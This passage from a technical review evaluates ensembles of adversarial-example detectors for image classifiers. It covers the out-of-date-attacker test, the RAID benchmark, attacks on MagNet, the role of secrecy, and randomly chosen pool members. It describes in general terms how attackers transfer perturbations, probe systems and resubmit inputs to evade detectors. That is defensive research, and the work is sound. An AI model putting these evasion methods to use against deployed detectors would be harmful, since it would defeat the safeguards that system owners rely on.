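- If the attack adds up several losses, the report should give results for a wide range of weights. The best weight for the attacker should lie inside the range. In the minimax test it was at the edge, so the search should have continued. The tester should also try an attack that works on one unmet condition at a time.

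- The report should state the norm and budget and show results for several budgets. If success falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing examples that it could have found at a smaller budget.

- The false positive rate should be one that the owner could accept in use. An ensemble that resists attacks at 5% may fail at 0.01%, because the looser thresholds let more attacked images through. The report should also count an attack as successful only if the same image fools the classifier and passes the ensemble.

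- The adaptive attack should do clearly better than a static one. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier whose accuracy was 63% under a static attack and about 57% under its inventors' adaptive attack. A better attack lowered it to 44%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

- The attack should work on each member alone, especially on members that other researchers have already broken. If it can't fool a detector that is known to be weak, its failure against the whole ensemble is no evidence that the ensemble is strong.

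## Testing a new detector against attacks made for the old pool

Adding a detector to an extensible ensemble makes an attacker's copy of it out of date. Granese and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker needs up-to-date knowledge of the pool to succeed. If they are right, a detector may be worth adding even if a fully informed attacker can beat it, because it would defeat attacks prepared before it was added.

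They didn't test this, since none of their experiments added a detector after preparing a joint attack.

### How to run the test

The tester takes the part of an attacker who has a full copy of the ensemble from before the addition.

1. Make a joint attack on the classifier and the old pool, and keep the images that fool the classifier.
2. Record the share of those images that pass the old ensemble.
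3. Add the new detector, and reset the thresholds so that the ensemble flags the same share of clean images as before.
4. Run the same attacked images through the new ensemble, and record the share that pass.

For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 attacked images pass the old ensemble. The new detector catches 550 of them, which leaves 400. Resetting the thresholds also lets through 10 images that the old ensemble had caught, so the attacker's success rate falls from 95% to 41%. Without the third step, the rate would appear to fall to 40%, and the difference can be much larger when the new detector raises many false alarms.

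If the search in the first step stops as soon as an image passes, the image's scores will be just under the old thresholds, where almost any change to the ensemble might catch it. The tester should aim for lower scores than necessary, as a sensible attacker would. It also helps to repeat the test with a retrained copy of an old member in place of the new detector. If the copy stops as many old attacks as the new detector does, the attacks were probably fitted too closely to the old members' exact parameters, and the new kind of evidence contributed little to the result.

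### Three detectors from 2017

We can read a small table from He and colleagues as a test of this kind. It covers the three CIFAR-10 detectors they combined under the any rule, each known by its first inventor's name. Gong takes the image as input, Metzen takes the classifier's hidden values, and Feinman compares the last hidden layer's values with those of training images. He and colleagues made attacks that fooled the classifier and one detector, then ran them on the other two. We can treat the attacked detector as the old pool and each of the others as a possible addition.

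| Attacks made for | Pass Gong | Pass Metzen | Pass Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Adding a new detector can stop most of the attacks made for the old pool or almost none of them. Adding Metzen to Feinman would have stopped 82% of them, while adding Feinman to Gong would have stopped 4%.

The extreme results probably have little to do with the attacker being out of date. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on CIFAR-10, the Feinman detector rated most adversarial images as more normal than the originals, even when the attack was not designed to fool it. A detector that weak would miss most attacks, whatever pool they were made for. An attack also needs little modification to pass it, so the images made for Feinman are probably close to those from a static attack. The Metzen detector missed 19% of static attacks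 in Carlini and Wagner's tests, almost the same as the 18% here, so the 82% is just its ordinary detection rate.

The Gong and Metzen detectors make a better test, because evading either one takes some effort. About half of the attacks made for one also evaded the other. This result is probably still too favourable to the defender, because each detector flagged only images it rated more than 50% likely to be adversarial, and He and colleagues don't report how many clean images they flagged at that threshold. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the Metzen detector flagged 28% of clean images. A threshold that flagged few enough clean images to be usable would let more of the old attacks through. The table also covers only about 100 images, so the 43% and 51% have standard errors of about five percentage points, and each old pool contains only one detector.

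### RAID

For larger pools, the closest evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) present *RAID*, a set of altered images for testing such detectors. They used PGD to raise the average loss of seven detectors at once, then tested the images on detectors that the attack had not used.

Eddoubi and colleagues first tried a leave-one-out design, attacking six of the seven detectors and testing on the one left out. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the success rate ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. Success rate here means the relative fall in AUROC, not the share of images that passed the detector, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.

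A detector left out of the pool isn't very new if a similar one stays in. Three of the seven detectors use CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. Two others, Corvi and Wang, are versions of the same convolutional network. Attacks made for any one of the CLIP detectors lowered the Corvi detector's AUROC by less than 5%, but attacks made for the Wang detector lowered it by 93.3%. The attack made for all six other detectors, including Wang, lowered it by 87.0%. The most resistant of the seven, which judges small patches of the image separately, had no similar detector in the pool.

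The attack on all seven detectors gives a fairer picture of what happens when an owner adds somebody else's detector. Eddoubi and colleagues ran it on five detectors that other researchers had trained independently.

| Detector | AUROC on unaltered images | AUROC under attack, 16/255 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 70% | 56% | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 78% | 60% | 22.1% |
| DDD | 89% | 67% | 24.9% |
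| DDA | 93% | 34% | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 78% | 15% | 81.1% |

The results again varied widely, and a detector's performance on unaltered images didn't predict how it did under attack. DDA was the best of the five before the attack and one of the two worst after it. The low success rates are less reassuring because Effort was a poor detector to begin with. But they also aren't far above the effect of random noise, which lowered the AUROC of the original seven detectors by an average of 10% to 16%, depending on the budget.

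The exact figures don't carry over to an ensemble of adversarial-example detectors. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, an image only had to fool a detector. A joint attack is harder because the image must also fool a separate classifier within the same budget. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real photographs to look generated, so the AUROC fell further than it would have if only the generated images had changed. They don't report a false positive rate for the attacked detectors or describe changes of 16/255 as imperceptible.

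Shared designs probably matter here too, because attacks often transfer between networks that have learned similar features. So an owner should prefer a new detector with a different underlying network as well as a different formula. But an attack that has to fool many different detectors at once can't rely on the quirks of any one of them, so it may transfer better to the new detector. A new detector may therefore catch fewer of these attacks when the old pool is more varied.

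According to Eddoubi and colleagues, a detector that fails their benchmark is almost certainly not robust, but one that passes may still be fooled by an attack made for it. The same applies to the out-of-date-attacker test.

### How long the surprise lasts

Attackers can study a detector once researchers publish it. The Metzen, Feinman and Gong papers appeared in February, March and April 2017, and Carlini and Wagner published attacks on all three detectors that May. An attack on MagNet was published six months after MagNet itself. The attacks took no longer than these intervals to develop, and an attacker who already has code for a similar detector may need much less time.

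The value of adding a detector depends on how long attackers take to adapt to it, relative to the time between additions. Suppose the owner adds a detector every six months, the attacker takes one month to adapt, and each new detector catches half of the attacks made for the old pool. If attacks arrive at a steady rate, the additions stop half of them for one month in six, or about 8% of all attacks. Adding detectors more often would help, but each one must be fitted and tested.

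Even this may be too generous, because an attacker can prepare for a newly published detector before the owner adds it to the ensemble. The attacker can include every promising published detector in the joint attack, whether or not the owner uses it, though this takes more computing time and perhaps a larger perturbation.

A new detector's advantage lasts longer against inputs that the attacker can no longer change. If a system keeps the images it has accepted, the owner can run the new detector over them and may find old attacks that nobody noticed, though the harm may already be done.

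### Whether secrecy should count

An owner might keep the new detector secret so that attackers take longer to adapt to it. How well this works depends on what is hidden. Hiding only the parameters gives little protection, as the MagNet defence showed. Meng and Chen (2017) assumed an attacker who knows MagNet's design and training data but not its parameters. MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input, both in its detectors and in a repair step that passes the reconstructed image to the classifier.

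Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, made adversarial images against them, and tested those images on a separately trained MagNet. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Compared with attacks on the undefended classifier, the average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

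The attackers set the thresholds on their copies of the detectors to flag 1% of clean images, while the real detectors flagged only 0.1%. This gave an image that passed the copies some margin against the real detectors. The loss for each detector also dropped to zero once the image passed it, so only the detectors that still flagged the image affected the search. The same method would suit the first step of the out-of-date-attacker test.

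*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks based on the L1 norm got past MagNet without taking the defence into account.

Hiding which kind of detector is in use should be more effective, since the attacker can't train a copy of an unknown design. But attacks made for other detectors can still transfer to it. In one example from Eddoubi and colleagues, a commercial detector classified a generated picture as fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation made for the Corvi detector, the commercial detector classified the picture as real with 91% confidence. Attackers can also infer a system's design from its answers. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who only submits inputs and sees whether the system accepts them. The attacker combined what these probes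 revealed about different groups of features to work out how to beat a majority vote.

An owner should therefore judge the ensemble by how it performs against an attacker who knows everything about it, and treat any benefit from secrecy as a temporary extra. Carlini and Wagner advise owners who want to claim that benefit to attack a copy of the actual defence. Attacks made on an undefended classifier are too weak to show that secrecy helps.

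### Choosing members at random

An owner can choose pool members at random for each input instead of hiding the pool. Meng and Chen proposed this for MagNet, modeling it on cryptography. An attacker may know all the autoencoders but can't predict which one will process a given image.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders trained with a penalty for resembling one another. They removed the detectors and used only the repair step. When the attack was made for the same autoencoder that repaired the image, the classifier's accuracy was essentially zero. When it was made for a different one, accuracy was above 90%. When the autoencoder for the repair was chosen at random, accuracy was about 81%.

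That 81% is 7/8 of 92.5%, because the defence fails when it happens to pick the autoencoder under attack, which is one time in eight. The result therefore depends on the attacker targeting only one of the eight. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that nobody had tried attacking all eight together, and predicts that doing so would take little extra computation. Carlini and Wagner's success with 32 copies makes that prediction very plausible. Autoencoders trained for the same task on the same data have weaknesses in common, so knowing some of them helps an attacker to fool the others, whereas knowing some cryptographic keys doesn't help to guess another.

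*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes a similar criticism of choosing among a few known classifiers, and adds that a system that runs only one model at a time can't detect attacks by comparing several models' outputs.

Random choice also helps an attacker who can try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one success. If a defence handles the input correctly with probability p each time, the probability that it handles all N attempts correctly is pᴺ. Suppose four of five detectors would catch an image and the system picks one at random. The image has a 20% chance of passing on the first attempt and an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. With the same thresholds, running all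 five under the any rule would catch it every time.

This comparison slightly favors the "any" rule, because that rule needs stricter thresholds to raise no more false alarms than a single member does. With those thresholds, some of the four detectors might miss the image. Random choice can therefore do better on a single attempt, and it takes about a fifth of the computation.

Some direct evidence also supports using randomness. Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of random forests, and reports in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* that they resisted attacks better in intrusion detection and spam filtering. *StratDef* (2022), a malware detection system, switches between models according to a planned strategy. The StratDef paper criticises earlier switching defences for using small groups of neural networks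 that differed only in their training, a weakness that an ensemble of different kinds of detectors would avoid.

DiffPure is a defence that adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, along with any perturbation. Lucas and colleagues report that under a PGD attack, the classifier's accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. They stress that most of the protection remained without randomness, but the loss of 21 percentage points is substantial and partly counts against their case. Switching between two fixed noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched full randomness. An attack aimed at all three patterns at once might remove much of that gain, as it probably would with eight autoencoders. For two other defences, the random and fixed versions held up about equally well.

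Random choice is most useful against attackers who have no copy of the pool and learn by probing it, because inconsistent answers make their searches harder. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against such attacks. An owner who can't run every member could therefore choose members at random, and could reuse the same members whenever an image is resubmitted so that an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. An attacker could still get a new draw by changing a few pixels, so the owner would also need to limit each sender's attempts.
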